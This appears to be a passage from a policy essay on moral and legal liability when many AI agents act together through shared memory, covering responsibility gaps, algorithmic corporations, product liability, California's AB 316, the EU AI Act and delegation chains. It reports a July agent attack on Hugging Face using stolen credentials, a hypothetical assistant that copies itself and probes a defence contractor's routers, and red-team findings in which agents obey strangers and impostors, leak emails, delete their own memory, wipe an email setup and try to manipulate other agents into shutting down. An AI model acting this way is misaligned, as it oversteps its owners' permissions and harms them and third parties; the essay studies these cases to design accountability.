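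Other philosophers, whose positions Tibebu and Shemtaga summarise, disagree about whether there is a responsibility gap and what to do about it. Peter Königs doubts that gaps are a real problem, because he thinks existing institutions can handle any remaining uncertainty. Daniel Tigard denies that AI creates a gap, and focuses on the duty to put things right rather than on past fault. Trystan Goetze argues that people can fill the gap by taking responsibility for a machine's actions, because they are morally entangled with the machine. These replies are more convincing about repair and compensation than about blame, since a victim may receive an apology and full payment even when nobody deserved punishment.

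A stronger reply is that someone chooses to use an unpredictable system. Matthias presents the gap as a consequence of using learning machines, and whoever decides to use them accepts that consequence, usually on behalf of people who had no say. A company that releases agents it can't predict knows at least that it can't predict them. If it also gives them a shared memory with unlabelled entries, any ignorance it later offers as an excuse is partly its own doing.

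This reply has limits, because design decisions in a large company also involve many people. At OpenAI, some people shaped the training, others switched off safeguards for the test, and the on-call staff who found the message board in June advised that the run could continue. The problem of many hands then reappears among the designers, although they are at least people who can meet the conditions for blame, in an organisation that can answer for them. Their fault may also be much smaller than the harm, since someone who takes a slight and reasonable risk is less to blame for a disaster than someone who intends it.

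Nobody would be responsible for a harm only if every person involved had taken proper care, they had no reason to expect that kind of harm, and the agents themselves could not properly be blamed. These conditions could all hold, but they are hard to meet together, and the July attack doesn't meet them, given the warnings OpenAI received.

These conditions would be easier to meet if agents from several firms shared a memory that nobody had designed, like the one that arose by accident in Barcelona. Nobody would have had List's design role for the whole group, and each firm could truthfully say it had chosen only its own agent. But each firm would also have chosen to let its agent act on entries from strangers, and would have to justify that choice.

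## Who answers in law when many agents act as one?

A court has to decide who pays for a harm even when philosophers disagree about who deserves blame. If a thousand copies of one model worked from one memory, the court may also have to decide whether they were one agent or a thousand. Shutting down only the copy that did the damage achieves little if the others have the same aim and notes.

### One agent or a thousand?

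*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) begins with an invented case set in 2030. A user lets an AI assistant speed up a slow home internet connection. The assistant makes 17 copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends cheap open-source agents to examine nearby routers. Three months later, the FBI visits the user because the home network has been connecting through a defence contractor's network. The open-source agents no longer exist, and nobody claims the agent that approved the connection.

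Investigators could be looking for the person or company behind an agent, which Arbel and colleagues call its "thin" identity. They could also be looking for its "thick" identity, meaning the boundary between it and other agents, so that a penalty falls on the agent that misbehaved.

Thin identity is usually enough for a victim who wants compensation. Arbel and colleagues quote Jack Balkin, who thinks the key question for law is only how to divide rights and duties among human beings, but they disagree because people who delegate work cannot watch every decision. They point out that if a Wal-Mart employee went on a murderous rampage, it would be perverse to let the law punish only Wal-Mart. The comparison works only if AI agents respond to penalties. Arbel and colleagues expect that they will, conscious or not, because a system that pursues goals adjusts when one route carries a greater penalty.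 They offer sceptics an online simulation, which is weaker support than a controlled experiment.

They count agents by what the agents are trying to achieve. They imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty, where Anna always gets the blame. If Betty cares nothing for Anna, punishing Anna will never deter Betty, so the law must tell them apart. But if both are content as long as either one succeeds, Anna will happily confess to everything while Betty carries on, so the law has to treat them as one.

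By this test, copies of a model are one agent if each counts any copy's success as its own. Sharing weights or memory is not enough. Arbel and colleagues allow that shared memory may be part of what makes something an agent, but two copies that share everything can still conflict if a user tells one to book a flight to Istanbul and the other to book one to Copenhagen. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 would probably count as separate, since they seem to have joined the attack mainly to further their own tasks.

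But courts can't observe goals directly. Arbel and colleagues concede that two instances may behave alike while pursuing different goals, and that nobody can yet read an agent's goals from its weights.

### The algorithmic corporation

They propose a new kind of company, the "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp, which would remove the need to inspect goals. Identifiable people would own it and AI agents would run it. It could hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Its first AI manager would receive a secret digital key and could issue limited permissions to other agents, for example to spend up to $100. Anything an agent did with a valid permission would be the company's act, and the company could not argue that a subordinate had exceeded its authority. A thousand copies acting under one company's key would therefore be one defendant, whether or not they were really one agent.

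Arbel and colleagues also expect A-corps to sort agents by their goals. An agent needs money and computing power to achieve almost anything, and a court could take both from an A-corp that did harm. Its AI manager would then have good reason to give wide powers only to agents that shared its aims. If the manager chose badly, those agents would waste the A-corp's assets and it would fail. The A-corps that survived would behave more or less like single agents.

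This may work in the long run, but the failures that weed out bad companies would also hurt outsiders. It is also unclear how careful the managers would be. In July, agents posted stolen credentials for anyone on the message board to use, although those agents owned nothing that a court could have taken.

A-corps would solve only part of the problem with shared memory. The company's keys show which agent authorised an act, but not what that agent had read. At the wholesaler, the shipping agent could have used a valid permission to release the ovens because of a false entry. If one A-corp ran all the agents, that would make no difference to an outsider. But if several A-corps wrote to the same memory, nobody could tell whose entry had caused the loss unless the entries were signed too.

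### Does the company shield its owners?

The owners of an A-corp would normally risk only what they had put into it. If it held $10,000 and caused $1 million of damage, the victim might recover only one per cent of the loss. The Future of Life Institute's *Should AIs be people too* warns that a firm could set up an AI entity, let it take risks the firm would not take in its own name, and allow it to fail when things went wrong.

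Arbel and colleagues reply that courts can already reach owners' personal assets when a company has too little capital, or when its owners mix its money with their own or use it for fraud. Owners who order a wrongful act are liable in any case, as are people who negligently build a dangerous system. Arbel and colleagues would accept unlimited liability if experience showed a need for it, but they favour limited liability, partly because it would encourage owners to register their agents.

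That answer is reasonable in principle, but the victim must prove one of the exceptions in court. A rule requiring each A-corp to hold enough capital or insurance to cover the risks it takes would be simpler and would protect victims even when the owner had done nothing improper.

Roman law had a similar compromise. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, note that masters could give an enslaved person a trading fund called a *peculium*. Creditors could claim up to the value of the fund, or the whole debt if the master had ordered the deal.

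Argentina may be the first country to try something similar. President Javier Milei's bill for "automated companies" would still require a human administrator and would make the company liable for damage its AI systems cause, according to CNA's *Argentina's plan for AI-run companies can't avoid humans*. Reports differ on how liable the people behind the company would be. Stanciuc (2026), in *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans*, mentions a human promoter with unlimited liability. Pessarini, in *Milei y su plan de crear un «laboratorio de impunidad artificial»*, describes limited liability, except that owners could lose personal wealth if the harm was intentional. A lawyer she interviewed doubts that anyone could prove intent when algorithms made the decisions.

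The academic proposal behind the bill included insurance, a committee of people who would share liability, and an off switch. Critics told Pessarini that the bill doesn't specify these. The bill was still in committee in late September 2026. By contrast, the American states of Idaho and Utah forbid granting personhood to AI, according to Mukherjee and Chang. It is debatable whether such laws would rule out an A-corp, where the legal person is the company.

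### Three existing rules and the facts they need

Until legislators create new kinds of company, courts will have to use existing rules. Suppose a hospital uses agents from three companies, all writing to one shared memory. Company A's agent admits a patient and writes, "Her son thinks she has had penicillin before." Company B's agent tidies the memory by deleting that note and writing "Penicillin tolerated" in its place, with no author recorded. Company C's agent then prepares the drug, no doctor checks the order, and the patient has a severe allergic reaction.

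Lawyers call an employer's duty to pay for employees' wrongs **vicarious liability**, but an AI agent is not an employee in the ordinary sense. Mukherjee and Chang note that the law treats AI as property, which can't be sued and has no liability of its own for an employer to share. Even if a court extended the rule by analogy, it would need to know who the agent was working for at the time. If company B's agent also tidies records for the hospital's insurer, somebody must establish whose work it was doing when it shortened the note.

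Srinivasan argues in a 2026 post for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal* that the rule poses a further obstacle because it requires a principal who authorised the specific act. This overstates the requirement, because employers can be liable for acts they never approved. American courts generally excuse the employer only if the employee was pursuing an independent purpose.

The patient may not need vicarious liability, because an organisation is also liable for its own carelessness in choosing and supervising those who work for it. She could argue that the hospital should never have let an agent dispense drugs based on an unsigned note. Not knowing who wrote the note would not defeat that claim, and may even help her.

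Under **product liability**, the law on defective goods, each maker of a part is generally liable if its own part was defective. Srinivasan observes that this assumes fixed parts chosen in advance, whereas one agent may pick another during a task. It is then hard to say whether the company behind the first agent "assembled" a product whose parts it never chose.

A shared memory adds another difficulty, because an agent's behaviour depends on what it has read since its maker released it. If company C's agent read "Penicillin tolerated" and gave the drug, it acted as a sound product would. If it read the son's guess and gave the drug anyway, it may well have been defective. The patient can't show which of these happened without a record of what the agent read.

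American law also centres on tangible goods, so whether it covers software is open to argument. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, expressly covers software. Under the directive, a court can order a company to disclose evidence and presume a defect if the company does not comply. This helps when a company conceals its logs, but a disclosure order can't recover logs that were never kept.

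Joint wrongdoing looks more promising for the patient, since joint and several liability would let her recover full damages from any one wrongdoer, who could then seek a share from the others. Srinivasan thinks a victim would still struggle to show what each company contributed if nobody had logged what passed between the agents.

Courts have sometimes made the defendants, rather than the plaintiff, bear the uncertainty about which of them was responsible. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters had carelessly fired towards a third, who could not show whose shot hit his eye. California's supreme court made each hunter prove that the shot wasn't his. Arbel and colleagues mention a Brazilian case in which a court ordered identical twins both to pay child support, because a DNA test couldn't show which was the father and neither would admit it.

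But both hunters had been careless, and it is not obvious that all three companies were. Company A's agent recorded the son's remark accurately. To prove this, company A needs the deleted note almost as much as the patient does, so a shared memory that loses its history can also leave an innocent party unable to defend itself.

### What California's AB 316 changes

In California, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff cannot plead that the AI caused the harm autonomously. *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, 2025) announced the measure, Assembly Bill 316, in October 2025. It has been in force since 1 January 2026 as section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code.

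The change is modest. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill, state law already held people responsible for injuries caused by a lack of ordinary care in managing their property. Supporters, in a letter on the University of San Diego (2025) website, described the bill as clarifying what even its opponents agreed the law should be. The section doesn't create a new right to sue, so the patient would still have to prove negligence, a defect or some other wrong.

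Srinivasan finds it unclear, when several companies' agents interact, which company loses the excuse that its agent acted on its own. The section's wording seems to rule out that excuse for all three companies, because they developed the agents, and for the hospital, because it used them.

The bigger gap is in the defences that the section expressly preserves. A defendant may still dispute causation and foreseeability, and present evidence that another "person or entity" was at fault. Company B could blame company C, but not company C's agent, which is presumably neither a person nor an entity in law. A jury would then have to divide fault among companies whose agents left behind only two words.

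Where liability depends on foreseeability, a company that can't say "the AI did it" may still say that no one could have foreseen what the AI would do, which is nearly the same excuse. As with moral blame, much will depend on how precisely the company had to foresee the harm. If it's enough to foresee that an agent may mistake a guess for a fact, this defense will rarely work.

### Providers and deployers under the EU AI Act

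The EU AI Act assigns duties by role. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name or trademark. A deployer uses a system under its authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. In the example, companies A, B and C are providers and the hospital is a deployer. A deployer or other third party can become the provider of a high-risk system, for instance by putting its own name on the system or substantially modifying it.

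The heaviest duties concern high-risk systems, which include some used in medicine, hiring and essential services. Providers will have to build these systems to record events automatically, and deployers will have to keep the logs they control for at least six months. According to a July 2026 report in *The National Law Review*, an amendment postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others.

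The roles are unclear when nobody has sold the combination of agents as a product. Each company can say that its own system worked as documented. The hospital might count as the provider of the combined system if it put that system into service under its own name, but the Act was not written for agents that find one another while working. Srinivasan notes that no single company may be able to see the whole chain of decisions, and that a deployer may not know which other agents its agent has called on.

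Even a clear breach of the Act would not by itself entitle the patient to compensation. The Act relies mainly on supervision and fines, and leaves compensation largely to other law, such as the Product Liability Directive and national rules on negligence.

Srinivasan would require companies to log every handoff between agents and to give each agent a verifiable identity. She also wants legislators to say how companies share liability. Legislators could make each company liable for all the damages, divide the damages by fault, or presume that the developer of the orchestrating agent is mainly responsible unless it proves otherwise.

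These proposals fit chains of delegation better than shared memories. An agent that reads a note somebody left on Monday has not received a handoff, so if the law required logs only at handoffs, the two words that harmed the patient would go unlogged. A presumption against the orchestrator's developer also works only if there is an orchestrator. The hospital didn't have one, and the main coordinator on the July message board had appointed itself.

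### Other ways to assign liability

One alternative is to treat a group of agents like a firm. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) use List and Pettit's theory of group agency to compare groups of AI agents with corporations. They expect the problem of many hands to arise in such groups, and propose layered protection through market rules, safety measures for each agent, monitoring and regulation. If the law made the group itself liable, a victim would have to show only that the group had caused the harm, and who wrote any one entry would matter only within the group.

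But a firm has known members and assets, and the July message board had neither. Tomašev and colleagues propose keeping agents in a controlled market, separate from the open internet and real financial systems, and having people check payments and code before they take effect outside. The operator of such a market would at least know which agents belonged to a group. Firm-like liability therefore seems best suited to groups that somebody has deliberately set up as a unit.

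Mukherjee and Chang prefer to assign responsibility to the people who shaped the agents. In their example, a user asks an agent, "CreatorBot", for a report on market trends, and CreatorBot creates several "ScraperBots", which copy large amounts of protected material. Nobody can sue the bots. The user gave a harmless instruction and could not supervise the copying, while the developer can say that its product has many lawful uses.

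Their method uses the agent's observable features as evidence about people. It treats how strongly the agent pursues a goal as evidence of intent, its ability to predict consequences as evidence of foresight, and its safety measures as evidence of how much care went into it. A court would put these findings into a diagram of who influenced whom and divide responsibility among developers, deployers and users, without making the AI a legal person.

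This would work well against OpenAI, whose training and test design helped produce the July attack. It would work less well for the patient, because the diagram needs to show what influenced what, and she can't tell whether company C's agent read the original note or the false summary. Evidence about design can show that a company built a careless agent, but not that this agent caused the injury.

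At Harvard, Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain have borrowed from medieval English law on animals. As Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* explains, they sort AI systems by how dangerous they are and whether anyone can be held to account for them:

| | Someone is accountable | No one clearly is |
|---|---|---|
| **Low risk** | Pomeranian: a city's advice chatbot | Fox: an open-source model that thousands of developers have copied and changed |
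| **High risk** | Pit bull: a system that helps rank emergency patients | Wolf: agents that earn money and create more agents without human oversight |

The owners of "Pomeranian" and "pit bull" agents pay for the harm their agents do, and pit bulls need closer regulation. The group recommends rules that keep "wolves" away from anything dangerous. Weinstock also proposes digital "dog tags" that state an agent's owner, permissions and authority. If nobody can trace an agent to a human, he would treat the agent somewhat like a corporation and compensate its victims from insurance pools or public funds.

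The scheme is easy to grasp, but it classifies agents one at a time. The hospital's three agents all had known owners, and the difficulty was working out which agent had harmed the patient. *Harvard Magazine* describes the July attack as a version of the wolf scenario, but OpenAI owned every agent, so the attack looks more like a pack of pit bulls escaping because their owner left the gate open.

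Strict liability for deployers would spare victims most of this investigation. The hospital would have to compensate the patient for harm its agents caused, even if it had not been careless, and could then try to recover the money from companies A, B and C. The hospital chose to let the agents share a memory and could have insisted on proper records. If it had not, and could not show which company was at fault, it would bear the loss itself.

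Making deployers pay first has drawbacks. A small clinic may be unable to examine the agents it buys, negotiate with their makers, or pay damages. Makers might also take less care. Compulsory insurance and a right to sue the makers would reduce both problems. If several hospitals shared the memory, the patient would still have to establish whose agents had harmed her, unless each hospital were liable for the whole amount.

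On balance, strict liability for deployers, backed by insurance, seems the best fit for shared memory. It depends least on the facts that such a memory tends to lose, and it gives deployers, who can keep the records, a reason to do so. Mukherjee and Chang's method could then help divide the damages between the deployer and the makers.

### One operator, or none

The law is clearest when one company runs every agent. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to compensate a passenger after its website chatbot misinformed them about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The same reasoning applies whether a company runs one chatbot or a thousand agents with a shared memory.

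California's suit against OpenAI may test how far that goes. Section 1714.46 may not apply, since it refers to AI that harmed "the plaintiff" and the July attack mainly harmed Hugging Face. If it does apply, OpenAI can't argue that its agents acted autonomously, but it can still dispute that the attack was foreseeable.

No court appears to have ruled yet on harm that several companies' AI agents caused together. Srinivasan expects that judges will have to improvise unless legislators act first.

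Agents with no evident operator are a harder problem. Some laws already recognise organisations that run largely on software. Arbel and colleagues point to Wyoming and Tennessee, where decentralised autonomous organisations can register as legal entities. Their members typically govern them through votes recorded on a blockchain. The Argentine bill would permit such organisations too, but would require their token holders to identify themselves. A former president of Bitcoin Argentina told CNA that this would be difficult in an industry built around anonymity.

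Those who most want to avoid liability are unlikely to register voluntarily. Arbel and colleagues admit that market pressure alone would not make them register, since a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car never chose to deal with it, and some customers prefer not to know who is on the other side of a deal. Their proposal would eventually require agents that act in public to work through a registered A-corp, and require businesses to check that they do. A business that failed to check could become liable alongside the agent.

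That would give victims someone to sue even when an agent's owner could not be found. An agent without an operator still needs computing power, and usually a way to pay for it, so some company will often have sold it one or the other. Legislators have barely begun to consider whether that company should be liable for what the agent does. Holding a cloud provider liable for every customer's agents would be harsh, but less so if the provider had never asked who the customer was.

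## Does giving every agent a clear principal solve the problem?

A victim who can't identify whose agent caused the damage has nobody to sue. One proposed remedy is to give every agent an identifier, tie everything it does to a principal, and name a person who can stop it. This would make it much easier to find out who gave an agent its powers. It would help less with explaining why the agent used them as it did, which is often the harder question when agents share a memory.

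### Identifying a running agent

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposed giving each instance of an AI system an ID. The paper compares this to an aircraft's tail number, which distinguishes one Boeing 747 from the others and leads to its maintenance history. The ID would combine a unique string with "attributes" of the instance, such as its test results, its earlier incidents or the company running it. If one instance created others, their IDs could link back to it. An investigator who caught an agent sending personalised propaganda could then trace that agent to the instance that launched it.

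Ordinary user accounts are too coarse for this because they don't separate two agents working for the same user. IDs are also easy to fake. Someone might alter an ID in transit, invent one and attribute it to a trusted issuer, or attach a genuine ID to a different agent. Encrypted connections and digital signatures protect against altered and invented IDs. To prevent misuse of genuine IDs, the issuer has to bind each one to its agent's outputs, and the reader must still trust the issuer.

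Chan and colleagues recommended only limited experiments with IDs, mainly where agents move money or contact people. Their working definition of an instance, roughly one chat session with one user, leaves out memory. They treat instances as causally independent unless they interact or affect something in common, such as a bank account. Agents that share a memory constantly affect it, so giving each agent its own ID doesn't show that they acted independently.

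### How a delegation chain works

An ID shows which agent acted, but not that anyone allowed the action. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) describes a way for outsiders to verify that they are dealing with an AI agent, that it acts for a particular person, and that this person has permitted the action. The design extends OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, existing protocols for logging in and granting access, which let a user give a calendar app access to their calendar. A user who wants an agent to book a flight would authorise it at a booking service that stores their card securely and enforces a spending limit, rather than paste the card number into the agent's instructions.

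Agents may also pass work to other agents, which requires a chain of permissions. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed standard, includes rules for these chains. The table shows how the wholesaler in the $40,000 example might use a chain if it added an agent to book lorries.

| Who signs the grant | Who receives it | What it permits | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company | Warehouse manager | Release and dispatch orders worth up to $100,000 | When she leaves the post |
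| Warehouse manager | Shipping agent | Release and dispatch orders worth up to $50,000, for cleared customers within their credit limit | After 30 days |
| Shipping agent | Booking agent | Book a lorry for the oven order | At 6 pm the same day |

Each row is a digitally signed grant. Under the OIDC-A rules, nobody may pass on more authority than they hold. For example, the shipping agent could not let the booking agent dispatch an order worth $60,000. The proposal recommends time limits on grants and treats a reliable way to revoke them as essential.

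The check happens when an agent tries to act. Suppose the shipping agent asks the wholesaler's stock system to release the ovens and presents its grants. The stock system checks that the agent is the one named in the grant and that every signature is valid. It also checks that no grant exceeds the one above it, that none has expired or been revoked, and that the order is within the limits. The system releases the ovens only if every check passes, and it then stores the chain of grants in its log.

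Reid and colleagues give an example of why the timing matters. A buyer authorises an agent to spend $20,000 on server hardware, then corrects the limit to $10,000. But the agent checked its authority only at the start of a negotiation lasting several days, and it closes a deal above the new limit. A second check just before the purchase would have prevented this. Once the seller has started to act on the deal, the buyer may have to go through a dispute process to undo it.

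The named person can stop an agent by revoking its grant, which also invalidates any grants the agent has issued. However, sub-agents may keep running and affecting systems that don't check grants. Reid and colleagues therefore recommend that shutting down an orchestrator also shut down its sub-agents, and that every agent have a limited lifespan in case the shutdown signal fails.

### The $40,000 shipment with a chain in place

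With this chain, the wholesaler's auditors could quickly see that the shipping agent released the ovens under a grant from the warehouse manager, who could have revoked it. If a logistics contractor had run the agent, the two firms would not need to argue about whose agent it was or who had given it permission.

But the ovens would still have left the warehouse, because the order would have passed every check with "Customer cleared" in the shared memory. The auditors would follow the chain to the warehouse manager and find nothing in it about the summariser, which never released any goods.

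The wholesaler could extend the chain to cover the clearance. If the grant had required a clearance signed by the credit department, and the summariser had no power to sign one, the stock system would have rejected the order. This would have prevented the loss, but only if somebody had realised beforehand that the clearance needed protecting. The wholesaler could hardly require a signature for every fact its agents rely on, such as the weight of an oven.

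### What official bodies recommend

Governments have begun to ask for clear principals, but so far they have mostly produced guidance and plans. In January 2026 Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a voluntary framework for AI agents. According to *Trust Without Trusting* (2026), the framework calls for each agent to have a verifiable digital identity and for an audit trail showing which agent acted and who authorised it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) quotes the authority as saying this is partly to "establish who holds accountability for each agent".

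The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched an initiative on agent standards in February 2026. *Trust Without Trusting* reports that a related concept paper from NIST's cybersecurity centre identifies a basic weakness: organisations commonly run agents as generic service accounts, with no dedicated controls on identity, authorisation or accountability. The wholesaler's shared "orders" account is an example. The concept paper is preliminary, and agencies and companies don't have to follow it.

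China's internet regulator wants a central register of agents. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists what people could look up there: an agent's developer, how it is deployed, its interface protocols, its declared capabilities and its compliance certificates. None of these identifies the principal behind a particular action. The register would help a victim find the company that made an agent, but not necessarily the customer who gave it the instruction.

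Reid and colleagues recommend giving each agent instance a persistent ID, linked to a named owner who oversees its setup and behaviour. Each agent should have its own permissions in the organisation's identity system, and should not use shared accounts or its principal's login. Where agents from several organisations interact, the organisations would need a shared identity system and a log that reveals tampering. Each organisation would sign the record of what its own agents did. The signature would commit it to one version of events, though it wouldn't prove that version true.

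But different suppliers may adopt incompatible standards, and Reid and colleagues point out that no institution is clearly responsible for connecting them. Microsoft's Entra Agent ID, for instance, handles agent identity within a single company. A chain that other companies can't read would be little use in a dispute between two firms.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Memo*, which summarises a 2026 workshop with the Brookings Institution, lists identification as one of five areas for action. The others are testing agents together, monitoring them continuously, reporting incidents, and creating incentives through liability, insurance and procurement. This seems right, because an ID alone doesn't detect harm or give anyone a reason to prevent it.

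### Agents that obeyed people other than their owners

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) studied six agents whose owners were known from the start. Each agent's owner controlled its setup and could change its permissions. The researchers set up the agents with OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a language model to tools, files and messaging services. Each agent had its own virtual machine and lasting memory, and could run commands, send email and chat on Discord. Four agents ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6.

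Over two weeks, twenty AI researchers tried to make the agents misbehave. The aim was to discover what could go wrong, so the results don't show how often such failures would occur in ordinary use.

The agents often did what people other than their owners asked. Doug and Mira carried out most of one non-owner's requests, such as listing files and transferring data, even when the requests did nothing for their owner. Another non-owner persuaded the agent Ash to hand over a list of 124 emails, and then the text of nine that were unrelated to him. Another agent, Jarvis, refused to reveal a Social Security number when asked for it directly, but disclosed it when asked for the full email containing it.

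Ash also obeyed an impostor. A researcher changed her Discord display name to "Chris", the name of Ash's owner. In the channel where they had already been talking, Ash noticed that her permanent user ID was the same and refused to obey. But in a new private channel, it accepted the name, deleted the files that held its memory and settings, and gave her administrative access. In a later test, a researcher posing as Chris got Ash to email its contacts an invented warning about a dangerous man.

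A delegation chain would probably have stopped the impostor, who could copy Chris's name but not his signature. However, the program that holds the files or sends the emails, not the agent, should verify the grant before acting on the agent's request. OpenClaw specified each agent's owner only in text, and Shapira and colleagues argue that a language model can't reliably authenticate instructions because it receives them as the same kind of text as everything else it reads.

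Some attacks failed. One agent rejected more than 14 variations on fake system commands and similar tricks, and observed that a label claiming authority does not confer it. But its good judgement in that test did not guarantee that another agent would refuse a more persuasive request.

### A named owner without real control

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. The person shields the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside. Requiring every agent to have a named owner could put employees in this position, because it is easier to write an employee's name in a register than to give that employee real control.

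If the warehouse manager has to approve 2,000 releases in an eight-hour day, she has about 14 seconds for each, with no breaks. Reid and colleagues warn that under this kind of load people trust automated results too readily, approve requests by reflex, and eventually lose the skills they need to judge them. If the ovens went missing, the log would still show that she had approved their release.

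Their remedies are to limit each reviewer's workload, pause less important agents when the queue grows too long, and give reviewers the power to halt or reverse an action. They also suggest planting known errors among the requests to see whether reviewers catch them. The results give the company evidence of whether its named owners have any real control. If reviewers miss most of the planted errors, the company can't fairly blame one of them for missing a real one.

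Stopping an agent also depends on noticing that something is wrong. When a researcher used guilt to push Ash into leaving its Discord server, Chris intervened after more than an hour and told it to stay, which it did at once. But when a non-owner told two agents to keep answering each other, they continued for at least nine days.

The scapegoat objection is strong against making one employee answer for everything an agent does, but much weaker against naming the company, which sets the workload and can reduce it. The wholesaler could name the warehouse manager as the emergency contact, make the IT manager answerable for the choice of summariser, and itself pay for any harm to outsiders.

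### Principals who disagree

An agent may have several principals who want different things. The wholesaler's summariser could work for both the sales department, which wants orders to go out quickly, and the credit department, which wants customers to pay first. South and colleagues suggest giving an assistant separate credentials for separate contexts, such as work and private life, so that a service can refuse an action that crosses from one to the other. This works when each task belongs to one context, but it doesn't help the summariser, whose job is to merge entries from both departments.

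Someone with authority over both departments has to decide in advance which one prevails. A chain can enforce that decision, for example by requiring the credit department's signature before a release, but it can't make the decision. If the principals are separate companies, they will need a contract. Without a rule, the agent may choose badly. Shapira and colleagues found that their agents tended to satisfy whoever spoke most urgently, recently or forcefully.

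Ash faced a conflict of this kind, although only one of the two people was its owner. It agreed to keep a secret for a researcher called Natalie, who then pressed it to delete the email containing the secret. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so with her approval it reset its entire local email setup. Chris had to reinstall the setup by hand, and the secret was still in the mailbox on the provider's website.

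Shapira and colleagues ask whether the fault lay with Natalie, Ash, Chris, the developers of OpenClaw or the company that trained the model. Chris, the named owner, had not restricted what Ash could do for strangers, so he is partly responsible for the weak controls. But it would be odd to treat the request as his, since he knew nothing about it and it damaged his own property.

### A valid identity and an unauthorised act

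An agent can have a genuine ID and a valid grant and still act for someone with no right to the result. Suppose the sales agent, which isn't allowed to release goods, asks the shipping agent to do it. The stock system would check only the shipping agent's grant, which is valid. Security engineers call this the "confused deputy" problem, and Reid and colleagues consider agents based on language models especially prone to it because the models rarely question whoever gives them an instruction.

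The remedy is to check the permissions of whoever made the request as well as those of the agent carrying it out. The shipping agent would have to show whose request it was acting on, and the stock system would detect that the sales agent wasn't permitted to release stock. An email system could also refuse to let Ash read Chris's messages on behalf of a stranger, as long as Ash couldn't present the request as its own.

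These checks depend on how precisely the grant is worded. A computer can easily check whether $40,000 is less than $50,000, but not whether a customer is "cleared" or a purchase is "reasonable". South and colleagues propose a method for translating permissions written in ordinary language into precise access rules that people can audit. The translation could be wrong, but a manager can at least read the rule before the agent acts on it.

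Permission also doesn't make an agent competent. In an example from South and colleagues, a doctor's AI agent logs in to a medical portal with credentials that don't list its limits. The agent has permission to see all of a patient's records, so the portal provides them, including a specialist's video assessment, which the agent can't process because it reads only text. The agent makes a diagnosis without the video, and the doctor overlooks its standard warning that it did not use all the information. If the credentials had listed the agent's limits, the portal could have asked for a human review.

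### What the agent had read

In the hardest case for delegation chains in *Agents of Chaos*, a researcher persuaded the agent Ash to help write a "constitution" for its Discord server. Ash saved a link to the document in its memory, but the researcher could still edit the document and later added "holidays" with special rules. On one of these, "Agents' Security Test Day", Ash tried to manipulate other agents into shutting down. It also removed people from the server because the researcher had added their names to a list of banned members. Without being asked, Ash shared the link with another agent and explained what the document was for.

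Ash already had the power to remove members. An investigator who traced that power back through the chain of grants would have reached Chris, even though the researcher had supplied the reasons for the removals. The document's edit history might have revealed the researcher's role, but only to someone who knew that Ash had consulted the document.

IDs could help a little. Chan and colleagues include an agent's external memory among the attributes that an ID might contain or link to. Such an ID would show what the agent could have read, but not which entry affected its decision. Links between an agent and the agents it created would not show this either, because one agent can influence another through a shared memory without creating it, instructing it or even knowing that it exists.

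A company therefore needs both a delegation chain and a log of what each agent read, and the two records may identify different people. At the wholesaler, the grants identify the warehouse manager, who can stop further shipments, while the history of the false entry identifies the IT manager, who can repair the summariser. A company may wrongly treat the signature on a grant as proof of fault because it is the easiest evidence to find.

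### Agents outside the system

On the open internet, nobody has the authority to issue IDs to every agent. Companies can identify the agents they run, but people who run agents on their own computers have no comparable issuer. Reid and colleagues cite research on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, which could identify only about 17,000 human principals behind more than 1.5 million agents, or nearly 90 agents per person. Someone with many identities can have them recommend one another, making an unreliable agent look reputable. Linking every agent to a verified person would reveal this, but Reid and colleagues note that verifying identities is difficult on a large scale.

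Clear ownership would not have prevented the July attack on Hugging Face, since every agent belonged to OpenAI. Visible IDs might have helped Hugging Face identify OpenAI sooner, but agents using stolen credentials could still have impersonated the credentials' owners. Some agents invented their own signatures, but these could not show that anyone had authorised the attack.

A service can restrict agents without IDs instead of banning them. Chan and colleagues suggest limiting how quickly such agents can make financial transactions. A complete ban would also exclude harmless agents whose owners can't easily get an ID.

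IDs can also endanger the people they identify. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) leaves open when an ID should reveal the user, and how to stop attackers from using IDs to target particular agents and their users. Chan and colleagues think including a user's identity may be appropriate only where the stakes are high, such as when an agent operates critical infrastructure. For most other uses, it may be enough to show publicly only that the agent has a principal, and to let investigators with good reason find out who it is.

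## Can agents share only what is needed and still be held to account?

A company can treat a shared memory the same way, letting most readers see little and an investigator with good reason see more. When the wholesaler's shipping agent decides whether to release the ovens, it needs to know that the credit department approved the order, but not the customer's bank balance. Selective disclosure means showing readers only the facts they need, in a form they can still check.

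The company can limit who reads an entry, limit what enters the shared memory, or let an agent prove one fact while hiding the rest. Limiting who reads an entry protects secrets, but a false entry such as "Customer cleared" can still mislead everyone allowed to read it. Limiting what enters can keep false entries out, but the company must still decide who should see the true ones. A proof shows who vouched for a fact, but the reader still has to trust whoever vouched for it.

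### Limiting who can read an entry

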